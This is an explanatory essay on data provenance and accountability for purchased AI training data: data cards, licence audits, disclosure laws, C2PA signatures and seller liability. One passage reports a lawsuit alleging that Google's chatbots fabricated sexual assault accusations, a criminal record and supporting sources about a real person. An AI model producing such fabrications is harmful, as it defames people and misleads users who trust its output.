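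Suppose Calder Data, an invented vendor, sells a developer 48,000 written answers to questions about faulty heat pumps. The card below uses the Alliance's eight areas and adds some basic entries.

| Field | Entry | Can the buyer verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Heat Pump Fault Answers, version 2.1 | Yes, against the contract |
| Issuer | Calder Data Ltd | Yes, in the company register |
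| Files | 12 files, with a checksum for each | Yes, by recomputing the checksums |
| Size | 48,000 answers in English | Yes, by counting |
| Source | 31,000 answers by 140 certified technicians; 17,000 adapted from four manufacturers' manuals | In part: the manufacturers can confirm, but the technicians are anonymous |
| Lineage | Calder merged two earlier versions, removed duplicates and corrected spelling | Seller's word, unless Calder supplies the earlier versions |
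| Data type and method | Text that people wrote without AI tools | Seller's word |
| Recency | Technicians wrote their answers between March and November 2025 | Seller's word, though a mention of a later product would disprove it |
| Legal rights | Technicians assigned their copyright; manufacturers license the manuals for AI training until 2030 | In part, if Calder shows the agreements |
| Privacy | Calder removed customers' names with a named tool | In part, by searching a sample for names |
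| Intended use | Training or grounding assistants for repair staff | Nothing to verify, but it is evidence of the purpose Calder had in mind |
| Restrictions | No resale | Yes, against the contract |
| Known limits | Few answers about units made before 2010 | Yes, by counting |

A checksum is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly produces a different string, so a match shows that the buyer has exactly the files that Calder described. It doesn't show how Calder made them. If a technician invented 500 answers before Calder calculated the checksums, the checksums will still match. MLCommons recommends leaving checksums out for files that are still changing, so a buyer of a live feed like Reddit's could use them only for material that the seller has finished updating.

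The entries a buyer can fully verify mostly describe the files as delivered or repeat the contract. Provenance concerns what happened before delivery, and for that the buyer must rely wholly or partly on Calder's word. A more detailed card can reduce this reliance. In Croissant, Calder could label every answer with an identifier for the technician who wrote it. The buyer could then ask for the certificates of ten technicians chosen at random, or notice that one technician apparently wrote 900 answers in a day.

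The wording of the fields matters too. IBM recommended that the Alliance ask which tool a seller used to protect privacy and drop a question about whether the data was anonymised. Anonymisation has several legal definitions, so an honest seller could easily give the wrong answer. A buyer can look up and test a named tool.

### What happens to records in practice

In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, audited 44 popular collections used to fine-tune language models, which contained more than 1,800 datasets. It traced each dataset to its original publication to find the licence its creators had chosen, then compared that licence with those shown on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where developers usually found the data.

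The websites gave no licence for about 70% of the datasets. More than half of the licences they did list were wrong, often more permissive than the creators intended. The auditors went back to the originals and reduced the share with no licence to about 30%. So in many cases the creators had written down terms that were lost as other people copied and repackaged the data. This supports the documentary view's claim that a record should stay attached to the data.

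Later audits also examined the sources of the datasets. In 2024 the Initiative examined nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in the widely used ones carried non-commercial restrictions. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), from LG AI Research, used an AI agent to trace the material inside each dataset. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences appeared to allow commercial use, only 605 (21%) still did once the researchers accounted for that material.

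These audits covered public datasets, which vendors can also use to build their products. A paying buyer has a contract to consult, but if the LG figure is even roughly typical, a vendor that checks only the top licence could sincerely tell its customers that the data is clear for commercial use and be wrong most of the time.

Even careful creators leave gaps in their documentation. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 papers that introduced datasets, mostly popular ones from Hugging Face, and found that the text of each paper could fill an average of 19.2 of 30 Croissant fields. For 500 of the papers, software extracted the answers without human review. The average was 21.7 for the other 102, which human reviewers checked. More than 90% of the papers covered intended uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter stated when the data was collected. Some of the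 missing information may be on the datasets' web pages, which the study did not count.

The same study shows that people can interpret the same fixed field differently. Reviewers judging whether the software had correctly identified each dataset's publisher agreed with one another slightly less than chance would predict. Some took the publisher to be the website that hosts the data, others the conference where the paper appeared, and others the authors' university. In a chain of resellers, that ambiguity could prevent a buyer from identifying the company they most need to find.

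NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, now requires datasets submitted to its evaluations and datasets track to include responsible-AI metadata in the Croissant file (NeurIPS, 2026). Commercial vendors face no comparable requirement unless their customers impose one.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked on the Initiative's audit, argue in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that each existing tool fails when used alone. Cryptographic signatures can show where a file came from, but they don't cover issues like copyright or privacy. A website's robots.txt file lists pages that automated programs are asked to avoid, but nobody can enforce it. It also records the choice of whoever runs the site, who may not have written the material. Datasheets and similar documents are far more detailed, but their adoption is uneven and readers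 can't easily check their accuracy.

Longpre and colleagues find a similar trade-off among the libraries that collect such information. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, is accurate and broad but holds little beyond addresses, times and the pages themselves. Hugging Face has a wide range of datasets, but its users supply much of the documentation and often get it wrong. The Initiative's library is accurate and detailed, but it is small because experts must compile it by hand.

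Longpre and colleagues propose a single framework that covers all types of data, lets software search the information and trace a dataset back through its sources, and allows someone to verify the entries. Croissant 1.1 has since combined several of these elements, including sources, licences and conditions of use. It does not verify the entries, however, so a file with an invented source can still be valid. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a poor standard could give users false confidence and impose costs that only large companies can afford.

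### What developers have to publish

California and the EU require AI developers to publish some information about their training data, including data they bought. These rules don't apply directly to data vendors, but developers need facts from their vendors to report on purchased datasets, so more buyers may ask for records.

California's law, AB 2013, applies to any generative AI system offered to the public in the state. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, written by a policy group that supports the law, a developer's summary of its training data must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the amount of data, its copyright status, whether it contains personal information, how the developer processed it and when it was collected. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) notes that an illustrator might learn from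 a summary which sources to investigate, but that the law does not require a searchable list of works.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argues that the law violates the US Constitution because it is too vague and compels the company to speak. CAIDP objects that much of what xAI calls its secrets is personal data and copyrighted work that it obtained from other people.

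On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which is not a final ruling that the law is constitutional (Loring 2026, *When Courts Become the Regulator*). xAI appealed, and California told the appeals court that the law serves an important public interest in transparency (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The court heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision as of 28 November.

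A win for xAI would do little to weaken the documentary view's central proposal, because a vendor could still give a full record to a customer who agrees to keep it confidential, and neither would have to publish it. The people the data describes would lose more, since they have no contract that entitles them to ask for the record.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the template, developers name large public datasets and list the web domains they scraped the most data from. For commercially licensed data, they state only whether they have licensing agreements with rights holders and what types of content the agreements cover. For private datasets from other suppliers, such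 as data intermediaries, they must name those that are already publicly known and can describe the rest in general terms. The public therefore learns less about a dataset a developer bought from a broker than about one it downloaded for free.

Developers have disclosed little about their data purchases. OpenAI's and Anthropic's technical documents are no more precise than their Californian summaries. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists non-public data from third parties and material from labelling services and paid contractors among its sources. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025) mentions information that the company works with third parties to access. These descriptions show that the companies obtain outside data, but not from whom or on what terms.

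Sellers have often disclosed more, because they want investors to know about the income. Before its stock market listing in 2024, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million. The market is therefore most visible where the seller is a well-known company with shareholders, while a small broker selling to a laboratory has little reason to announce anything.

### Records that sellers write about themselves

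Critics of the documentary view object that a seller who describes its own product will write an advertisement. *Disclosure or Marketing?* is the best empirical support for this objection. It concerns AI systems sold to US local governments, so the evidence about datasets is indirect, but the incentives are similar. A coalition of public agencies asks vendors to complete the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions. The researchers analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them.

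Two researchers scored the forms on a three-point scale for how much they disclosed. On training data, 22 of the 39 got the lowest score. Another ten identified the type of data but seldom how the vendor had obtained it, and the other seven got the top score. Typical answers were that customers' staff had trained the model or that it had learned from "tens of thousands of images". Vendors were much better at explaining what their product was for. Several answered a question about performance with business benefits, such as cutting report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent.

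The interviews help explain these answers. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and vendors saw them as a chance to reach customers. Vendors also feared that competitors would use public-records laws to obtain anything detailed. Some could not have answered fully because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about its training. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, so a vague answer can pass.

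But some information is missing because nobody thought to write it down at the time, not because of marketing. Most of the researchers in Arda and colleagues' sample left out the collection dates, even though they weren't selling their datasets.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* recommends treating a form as the start of a conversation. If a vendor writes that people review every decision for bias, an official can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. The paper says the forms are unlikely to work as evaluations on their own and suggests combining them with independent audits and product trials.

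Defenders of data records also reply that the FactSheet is voluntary and often public, and that a vendor seldom suffers for a vague answer. A data card for a paid dataset, by contrast, can be confidential, and the buyer can write its entries into the contract as warranties. If Calder's card says that people wrote every answer without AI tools and this proves false, the buyer can claim damages, so the seller has good reason not to exaggerate. But the threat of damages works only if the buyer has some chance of discovering the falsehood, and a liability cap weakens it.

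Warranted cards could also make honest sellers too cautious or lead dishonest ones to give convincing but false answers. A broker may hold records from a supplier that closed years ago and not know how the supplier collected them. If buyers reject any card with a gap, the broker has a reason to guess. Buyers would learn more if they accepted "unknown" as an answer and paid less for data with such gaps.

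## What a signed C2PA record proves about bought data

A reseller can rewrite a data card before passing it on, and the next buyer may have no way to notice. Cryptographic signatures are meant to make such changes detectable. The main standard for signing records of origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A C2PA manifest is a signed record, bound to a file, of who made or changed the file and how. C2PA designed the technology, which it markets as Content Credentials, mainly for photographs, video and sound, so it fits some purchased data much better than others.

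### How the record works

The standard relies on hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash is a checksum, like those on Calder's data card, that nobody knows how to reproduce with a different file. A digital signature uses two matching numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software computes the signature from the private key and a message, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature fits that exact message.

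A signature shows only that the holder of a particular key signed, so a reader also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate links a public key to a name and is signed by the organisation that issues it. C2PA publishes a trust list of the issuers it accepts. Since version 2.0 of the specification, in January 2024, that list has covered certificates for hardware and software, so the signer of a photograph is normally a camera or an editing program, not the photographer.

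In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) explains how a camera builds a manifest. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, has the same basic structure. The camera first writes statements, called assertions, about details such as its model and where it took the picture. One assertion contains the hash of the image, which ties the manifest to that picture. The camera then writes the claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it with its private key. It stores the assertions, claim and signature in the image file.

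A validator, the program that checks manifests, confirms the signature on the claim and recomputes the hashes. If someone alters a pixel, the image no longer matches its hash. If they change that hash to hide the alteration, the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature fails. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if it passes these tests and "trusted" if the validator can also trace its certificate to an issuer on the trust list.

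The claim in a signed C2PA record separates assertions the signer made from those its software gathered from elsewhere. A buyer who wants to rely on an assertion should check which kind it is.

When someone edits a signed photograph in a program that supports C2PA, the program writes a new manifest that lists the original as an "ingredient". It normally also copies the original's manifest into the new file, so a reader can trace the picture back through each edit. If one program in the chain doesn't support C2PA, the history can end there.

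### A purchase of 10,000 photographs

Suppose Harrow Pictures, an invented agency, sells a developer 10,000 street photographs to train a system that spots damaged roads. The developer runs a validator on them.

| Result | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Intact manifest, signer on the trust list | 2,600 |
| No manifest | 6,900 |
| Intact manifest, unknown signer | 400 |
| Manifest does not match the image | 100 |

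For the 2,600 signed files, the developer learns which camera or program signed each one and that nobody has changed the protected content since. If an editing program signed the final version, the developer may be able to see that someone cropped the picture and compare it with the camera's original. The developer still doesn't know whether Harrow had the right to sell these pictures, because a photograph copied without permission keeps its manifest. It also can't be sure that a picture shows a real street, because a camera will sign a photograph of a screen like any other.

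The developer learns almost nothing about the 6,900 files without manifests. They could come from an older camera, a website that strips manifests, or an image generator. Kaye and Dixon warn in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that missing C2PA data can itself count against a file, which would be unfair to photographers with older equipment.

Some lost manifests can be recovered. C2PA's implementation guidance describes how a creator can keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and put an invisible watermark in the picture that links to it. Software can also search the repository using the picture's fingerprint, which survives resizing. Both methods work only if the creator stored a copy. Fingerprint matches are approximate, so the guidance recommends that a person review them, which would be slow for thousands of files.

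The 400 files from an unknown signer have not changed since someone signed them. The name on the certificate is weak evidence of who that was, because anyone can use free software to make a certificate in Nikon's name. But if all 400 files were signed with the same key, they probably have a common source, and the developer can ask Harrow who it is. If Harrow identifies a regional news agency that can prove it holds the key, the developer can add the agency's certificate to the trust list in its validator. Any buyer can make the same arrangement with a vendor when they sign the contract, without waiting for C2PA to recognise the vendor.

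Someone changed the remaining 100 photographs, or their manifests, after signing. Harrow may have shrunk them for delivery, so the developer should ask for the originals before suspecting fraud.

A valid signature therefore establishes that the holder of a certain key signed the record and that nobody has since changed what the signature protects. This proves integrity from the moment of signing onwards, but only part of authenticity. It doesn't prove that the content is true or that anyone obtained it lawfully. Under its principles, C2PA checks whether provenance data belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering, but doesn't judge whether the data is good or bad. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the same distinction and shows that a file can have a valid manifest and a watermark that contradict each other.

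### Datasets, text and permission to train

A vendor can sign a dataset as well as a single picture. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends one manifest for a dataset stored as a single file. For a larger collection, the vendor can sign a list of every file's address and hash. Harrow could do this for all 10,000 photographs, even though most have no manifest of their own. Like the checksums on Calder's card, the signed list would expose a poisoned file that an attacker substituted after the signing, but not one that was already in the collection.

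C2PA supported pictures before it supported text. Version 1.4, in 2023, allowed manifests to be embedded in Word and Excel files. Version 2.3 added a method for plain text, which stores the manifest in invisible characters. Software that cleans text for training may well delete those characters. The AI guidance, which seems to predate this method, recommends a separate "sidecar" file for text and binary datasets. A sidecar is also the simplest choice for a table of broker records, if each reseller passes it on.

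Both methods sign the whole file. If a broker copies 200 rows from a signed table into another table, the rows lose their manifest. The same happens when a deployer splits a signed article into passages for an index. The deployer can check the article's manifest before splitting it and store the result with each passage.

Developers can sign models too, and list the training data as an ingredient with its hash. For a fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further on a smaller dataset, the guidance calls for two ingredients, the base model and the additional data. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes how a generated picture's manifest can also refer to the training data. But if an ingredient has no manifest, a validator marks its provenance as unknown and does not reject the file for that reason, so a model can have a valid manifest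 that lists a dataset of unknown origin.

The core C2PA standard does not cover permission to train. Early versions had an assertion for it, which C2PA removed in version 2.0. When an EU consultation referred to C2PA's assertions on text and data mining, C2PA (2026) replied that its specification has none and that such technologies are out of scope. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, now maintains such an assertion. Its draft *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) lets a signer mark each of four uses, including generative AI training, as allowed, not allowed or constrained. Users must treat "constrained" as a refusal unless they have further information, which can be free text that software may not be able to apply.

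Hardly any news publisher uses the CAWG training and data mining assertion. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, scanned 502 publishers and found the assertion at only one, IPTC itself (*CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion*). Even when a seller includes it, a buyer learns only what the signer chose to permit, and the signer may not own the rights.

### Signing failures

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera, presenting it as protection against falsified images. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a way around it. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he put an image file from a camera without C2PA on the Z6 III's memory card and used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black frame. The Z6 III signed the result as its own photograph. Horshack also wrote software that converts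 ordinary image files into Nikon's format and used the camera to sign an AI-generated image.

The camera put a genuine signature on a false account of where the picture came from, so Horshack did not have to break any cryptography. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon told users it had confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then revoked all the certificates it had issued.

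Revoking a certificate warns people not to trust it only if validators check for the revocation. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites kept accepting the falsified images. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November 2025. Months later they ran the AI image through two validators from C2PA's certification programme. Adobe's validator reported a valid signature and the other reported an invalid one, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

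Golaszewski and colleagues trace this to the specification, which makes the check optional because of privacy concerns. The specification also forbids using downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which they think would protect privacy better than the permitted method, querying an online service.

Their study describes other weaknesses that affect data buyers. C2PA lets an independent service timestamp a manifest, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it unnoticed. A buyer therefore can't rely on it to show that a photograph is older than modern image generators. The specification also allows signers to leave some bytes out of the hash so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores the GPS location in those bytes. The researchers changed the location in one picture, and a certified validator displayed the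 false location. If Harrow's customer used such locations as training labels, the signature would not protect them.

Some signed files also later fail the check even though nobody has changed them. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues blame such failures partly on expired certificates. A buyer can reduce this problem by checking files on arrival and keeping the dated results.

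C2PA (2025) defends its design as combining established, "battle-tested" technologies. Golaszewski and colleagues agree about the underlying cryptography but criticize how C2PA combined it. They also report that C2PA certifies products largely on the makers' own statements, without examining the code. Some of their suggestions were adopted in the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, but version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Until C2PA fixes these faults, a buyer should not rely on a single validator.

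### How often manifests survive

C2PA (2026) reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of its standard, but very few images on news websites have a manifest. On 1 November 2026, IPTC's *Metawatch* examined 7,350 images from 477 news sites in 122 countries and found manifests in about 40 of them (0.54%). IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports 15 out of 6,845 for July. At the November rate, about 54 of Harrow's 10,000 photographs would have manifests.

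These figures don't separate pictures that were never signed from pictures that later lost their manifests. A better guide to loss is the share that kept any ordinary caption and credit information in IPTC's format, which was 9.9%. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch*, publishers sometimes strip this information, and content delivery networks sometimes do so automatically. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), by a supporter of the standard, reports great difficulty finding even one signed photograph online that came entirely from ordinary commercial products. Quinn (2025), in a presentation for IPTC, calls the ease of stripping signed metadata "an obvious shortcoming".

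A company that scrapes pictures from websites will therefore rarely have manifests to pass on. An archive can do much better if it keeps the files its photographers sent and delivers them unchanged, and a buyer can ask for those originals in the contract. However, C2PA's guidance accepts that a publisher may want to remove all details of how someone took and edited a picture and leave only its own publishing information. That may protect a photographer, but it removes the part of the history that a data buyer most wants.

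### Proving what went into a model

If a developer signs a model and lists its training data, the signature doesn't prove that the developer used that data. Tests on the finished model can't reliably show whether a particular record was in the training set either, so researchers have tried to prove how a model was trained.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for proving that a model was fine-tuned on particular data. Before training, the developer combines hashes of all the data, with its sources and licences, into one short string called a commitment. The developer then fine-tunes a public model, and for each step the software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. The software combines these into a single proof that the released model came from training the public one on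 the committed data under the stated rules.

Checking the final proof, a file of about 4 to 6 megabytes, takes less than a fifth of a second. Producing it takes much longer, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for each training step, so one machine proving 10,000 steps in turn would need about two to three and a half days. The system also has to simplify some of the arithmetic, which raised a standard measure of prediction error by 2–3%.

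That may be acceptable when a licence dispute is likely. The system can enforce quotas on how much material a developer draws from each source, so a vendor could confirm that its customer had kept to an agreed limit without seeing the customer's other data. But the test covered a method that trains a small add-on to an existing public model. The proof doesn't cover the much larger dataset used to train that model, and proving every step at that scale would take far more computation.

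The proof also does not show that the committed data is good. Akgül and colleagues write that "verification of training is hollow without credible claims about the data". If Calder's 500 invented answers were in the dataset, the proof would still show that the developer had trained on them correctly.

### What signing adds to accountability

Defenders of signing can argue that although a signature doesn't prove a statement true, it ties a false one to someone who can answer for it. Suppose Calder signs its data card and the list of its files' hashes. If the buyer later finds 500 invented answers, Calder can't say that the buyer altered the files or that it had delivered a different version. The two sides can then argue about whether Calder broke its warranty, not about what it sold. Media City Bergen (2025) describes a similar benefit for newsrooms, which can check content as it arrives and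 have their own work attributed to them when it appears elsewhere.

This argument is strong when the vendor is the signer. It is much weaker for Harrow's photographs, because the signer is usually a camera or a program and the buyer has no contract with its maker. Work to add the identities of people and organisations is under way outside the core standard. Even then, a signature, like a warranty, deters lying only if buyers sometimes discover the lie. It also does little for people outside the sale, such as the drivers whose records General Motors sold.

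The Nikon case partly supports both sides. The false pictures were traceable to one manufacturer, which could suspend its service and withdraw its certificates. But a buyer using Adobe's validator months later would still have seen a valid signature.

A buyer could test whether signed photographs have more accurate captions by taking 500 signed and 500 unsigned photographs from the same agencies and asking the photographers when and where they took them. If the captions were wrong equally often, a signature would be evidence that the file had not changed since it was signed, and little else. If the signed photographs had more accurate captions, buyers could also treat a signature as evidence of a careful seller, even if signing did not cause the care.

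Validators need a separate test. C2PA or an independent laboratory could keep a public set of files with revoked certificates, replaced timestamps and altered locations, and run every certified validator on it after each new version of the specification. Until validators reliably flag those files, a buyer who depends on a date or a location should confirm it with the source, even when the signature is valid.

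## The view that the seller should answer for accuracy

Even a record with a valid signature may have been wrong to begin with, so someone has to check it against the person, company or event it describes. Supporters of the third view think this is the seller's job, even if the contract offers the file "as is".

Supporters of this view argue that the seller knows more than the buyer about where the data came from. A broker can look up which court or supplier a criminal record came from, while its customer may receive one merged row with no sources. The seller also delivers the same records to many customers, so it can check them once on behalf of all. When it finds an error, it can correct the master copy so that later deliveries don't repeat it.

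### One check by the seller or twenty by its buyers

Legal scholars' general rule for such cases is to put the duty on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Guido Calabresi of Yale Law School developed the idea in a 1970 book on accident law. If a manufacturer can fit a $10 guard to a machine, and each owner would have to spend $50 to make it equally safe, the law should make the manufacturer responsible.

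The rule addresses a lemons problem, in which data buyers often can't judge quality even after they have paid. If they could, they would pay more for checked data and the rule would be unnecessary. Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi (2026), in *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange*, point out that tampering or a forged history surfaces late and only in part, perhaps as a fault in a trained model. The owner of a bad used car soon finds out and can warn others, but a developer may never connect its system's mistakes with one of the hundreds of datasets it bought.

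Suppose Merrow Data, an invented broker, sells a file on 200,000 small businesses to twenty companies. The file has a 10% chance of being seriously wrong, which would cost each buyer $200,000. Tracing 1,000 records to their origins would catch a bad file 80% of the time. Merrow knows its sources and can do this for $30,000, while a buyer would have to find the sources first and would spend $50,000.

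| Who checks | Cost of checking | Expected losses avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Each of the twenty buyers | $1 million | $320,000 | $680,000 worse |
| Merrow, once | $30,000 | $320,000 | $290,000 better |

A check would save each buyer an expected $16,000 (10% × 80% × $200,000), much less than the buyer would spend on it. So no buyer will check, even though the twenty together would gain a great deal from a check. Merrow could recover its costs by charging each buyer $1,500 more.

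Merrow might not trace the records unless the law requires it, because buyers can't see whether it did and a rival could claim to have done the same work and charge less. A warranty would help, but a liability cap would weaken it. Neither Merrow nor its buyers take into account the harm to a small business that the file wrongly describes as insolvent.

The result depends heavily on the number of buyers. With one buyer, Merrow's $30,000 check would avoid only $16,000 of losses, and with two it would barely pay for itself. The argument is therefore weak for commissioned data that a vendor sells only once. Relying on one check is also risky, because if Merrow misses the fault, all twenty buyers receive it. If twenty buyers had checked independently, at least one would almost certainly have found it, though it might not have told the others, especially if they were competitors.

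### How US credit reporting law does it

US law has imposed a duty like this on one kind of data seller, the credit bureau, for more than fifty years. Before 1970, people whom the bureaus had described falsely had little chance in court. James Andrews, a professor of business administration, explains in The Regulatory Review's *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability* that the bureaus presented themselves as passive compilers who could not verify their sources. Courts routinely accepted this defense unless the bureau had acted with malice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 replaced the malice test with a set of duties.

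Under the U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures*, an agency that prepares a report on someone must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". This high standard applies to the procedures, so an agency that took reasonable care and still got a record wrong has not broken it.

The Act also makes reports traceable. Anyone can ask an agency for the information in their file, its sources and the names of those who obtained a report on them in the past year, or in the past two years if the report was for employment. A company that buys reports to resell them must tell the agency who the final user is and what the report is for. No comparable rules apply to a file that passes from broker to broker before reaching an AI developer.

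Many of the errors came from furnishers, companies such as banks and debt collectors that supply information to the agencies. Congress gave furnishers their own duties in 1996. Under the U.S. Code, a furnisher must not report information that it knows or has reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate, and one that reports regularly must promptly correct errors it discovers. A regulation called the Furnisher Rule also requires furnishers to have written accuracy policies. According to guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), these policies should include internal controls such as random sampling, and a furnisher's records should support whatever it reports.

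Disputes help catch errors that sampling misses. Suppose a credit report wrongly shows that a woman missed three payments on a car loan she never took out. She complains to the agency, which passes the complaint to the lender. The lender must investigate and reply, normally within 30 days of the agency receiving the complaint. If the entry is wrong, or the lender can't verify it, the lender must change it, delete it or permanently stop reporting it. If the lender doesn't reply in time, the agency must delete the entry. The woman therefore doesn't have to prove that the debt is false.

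If a similar rule covered data sold for AI, a broker would have to trace a complaint about one row to its supplier and send the correction to every customer that had bought the row. The correction would come too late for a developer that had already trained on the row.

Furnishers keep considerable protection even under this law. A furnisher that gives consumers an address for complaints is exempt from the ban on reporting information it has reason to doubt, although it may not report an error that a consumer has correctly pointed out. Consumer Attorneys' *The Statutory Architecture of Furnisher Duties Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681s-2(b)*, a law firm's explanation, notes that only government bodies can enforce the general duty of accuracy. A consumer can sue a furnisher only over its handling of a dispute, and only after raising the dispute with an agency. The Act gives the right to damages to the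 person in the report, so a company that bought a wrong report would still have to rely on its contract.

### Licensed archives and scraped text

Andrews uses a lawsuit to argue that AI law should develop in the same way. In October 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware, alleging that its chatbots had invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him. Google replied that it had not published the statements, that Starbuck could not name anyone who relied on them and that it had warned users about mistakes. Andrews likens these arguments to the credit bureaus' old defences.

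On this argument, whoever can verify the information should be responsible for it. Licensed news archives, academic publishers and medical databases resemble furnishers because they document where their material came from and can check it. Scraped text has no accountable source, so the company that gathers it should answer for the results.

The comparison works better for some archives than for others. A lender reports its own dealings with a borrower and can check an entry against its own books, whereas a newspaper mostly reports on other people's dealings. A newspaper can easily confirm that it printed an article in 1998 but may no longer be able to confirm that the article was right, so it can guarantee authenticity much more easily than accuracy. In the United States, the First Amendment would also limit any law that punished a newspaper for honest mistakes. The comparison fits medical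 databases better, since their publishers revise them and their customers pay for facts.

Andrews does not classify data brokers, which resemble both groups. They can usually name their suppliers, as a licensed archive can, but often cannot check what the suppliers sent. Credit reporting law suggests how to treat them, because credit reporting agencies are also intermediaries and must take reasonable care over information they did not create.

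Starbuck's lawsuit is an awkward example because it involves no data seller. He alleges that Google's systems made up both the accusations and the sources cited for them, so checking purchased data would not have prevented either.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused Google's request to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Adams applied Delaware's low standard for starting a lawsuit, under which a case can proceed if the plaintiff could possibly win, assuming the allegations are true. Starbuck is suing over 22 statements from August to October 2025. He says he got a reply from Google's own AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge thought this might be true and left it for the parties to investigate.

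The court also could not yet weigh Google's warnings to users, because it had no evidence of which warnings people saw. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that Google relied on, similar warnings helped OpenAI win, but only after both sides had produced evidence.

As a public figure, Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice, meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. He says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams accepted that the letters might help to show what Google knew, but in a defamation case they are only evidence of a state of mind. Under a law modelled on credit reporting rules, the first letter would have required Google to investigate within about 30 days, without Starbuck having to prove malice.

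The ruling does not decide whether an AI company is liable for false output, and it does not address who should answer for training data. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck earlier brought a similar case against Meta and dropped it.

### Action against sellers of inaccurate records

The FTC can already act against a seller that promises accuracy without good reason. In 2023 it brought a case against TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, two websites that sell background reports on individuals by subscription. According to the FTC, they advertised "the MOST ACCURATE information available to the public" and told people that someone had a criminal or arrest record when the record was merely a traffic ticket.

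Fischer and Grant, in *The truth about privacy*, explain that the companies got their information from third parties, often other data brokers, whose own terms disclaimed its accuracy. The companies allegedly did nothing to verify it. Thousands of people used the "Flag as Inaccurate" button on the websites, but the FTC alleged that nobody investigated their reports. The settlement included $5.8 million in penalties.

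The suppliers had disclaimed responsibility for errors, and the websites then sold the same records as the best available. The FTC charged the websites over their own advertising, but that charge would not have worked against a broker that had promised nothing.

The FTC's additional use of the Fair Credit Reporting Act therefore matters. Both websites posted notices that they were not reporting agencies and that customers must not use the reports to choose tenants or employees. The FTC treated them as agencies anyway, because they assembled information about people and sold it to others. A 2014 FTC case against Instant Checkmate, which ended with a $525,000 penalty, had not fixed the problem.

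In October 2023 the credit bureau TransUnion and its tenant-screening subsidiary agreed to pay $15 million over eviction records. Fischer and Grant describe allegations that the reports listed the same case more than once, gave wrong outcomes and gave the amount a landlord had asked for as the amount the court had awarded. TransUnion got its records from LexisNexis, which let people have sealed cases deleted, but TransUnion had no procedure for deleting them from its own reports, so the corrections never reached landlords. An AI developer that buys a copy of a broker's file once could easily have the same problem.

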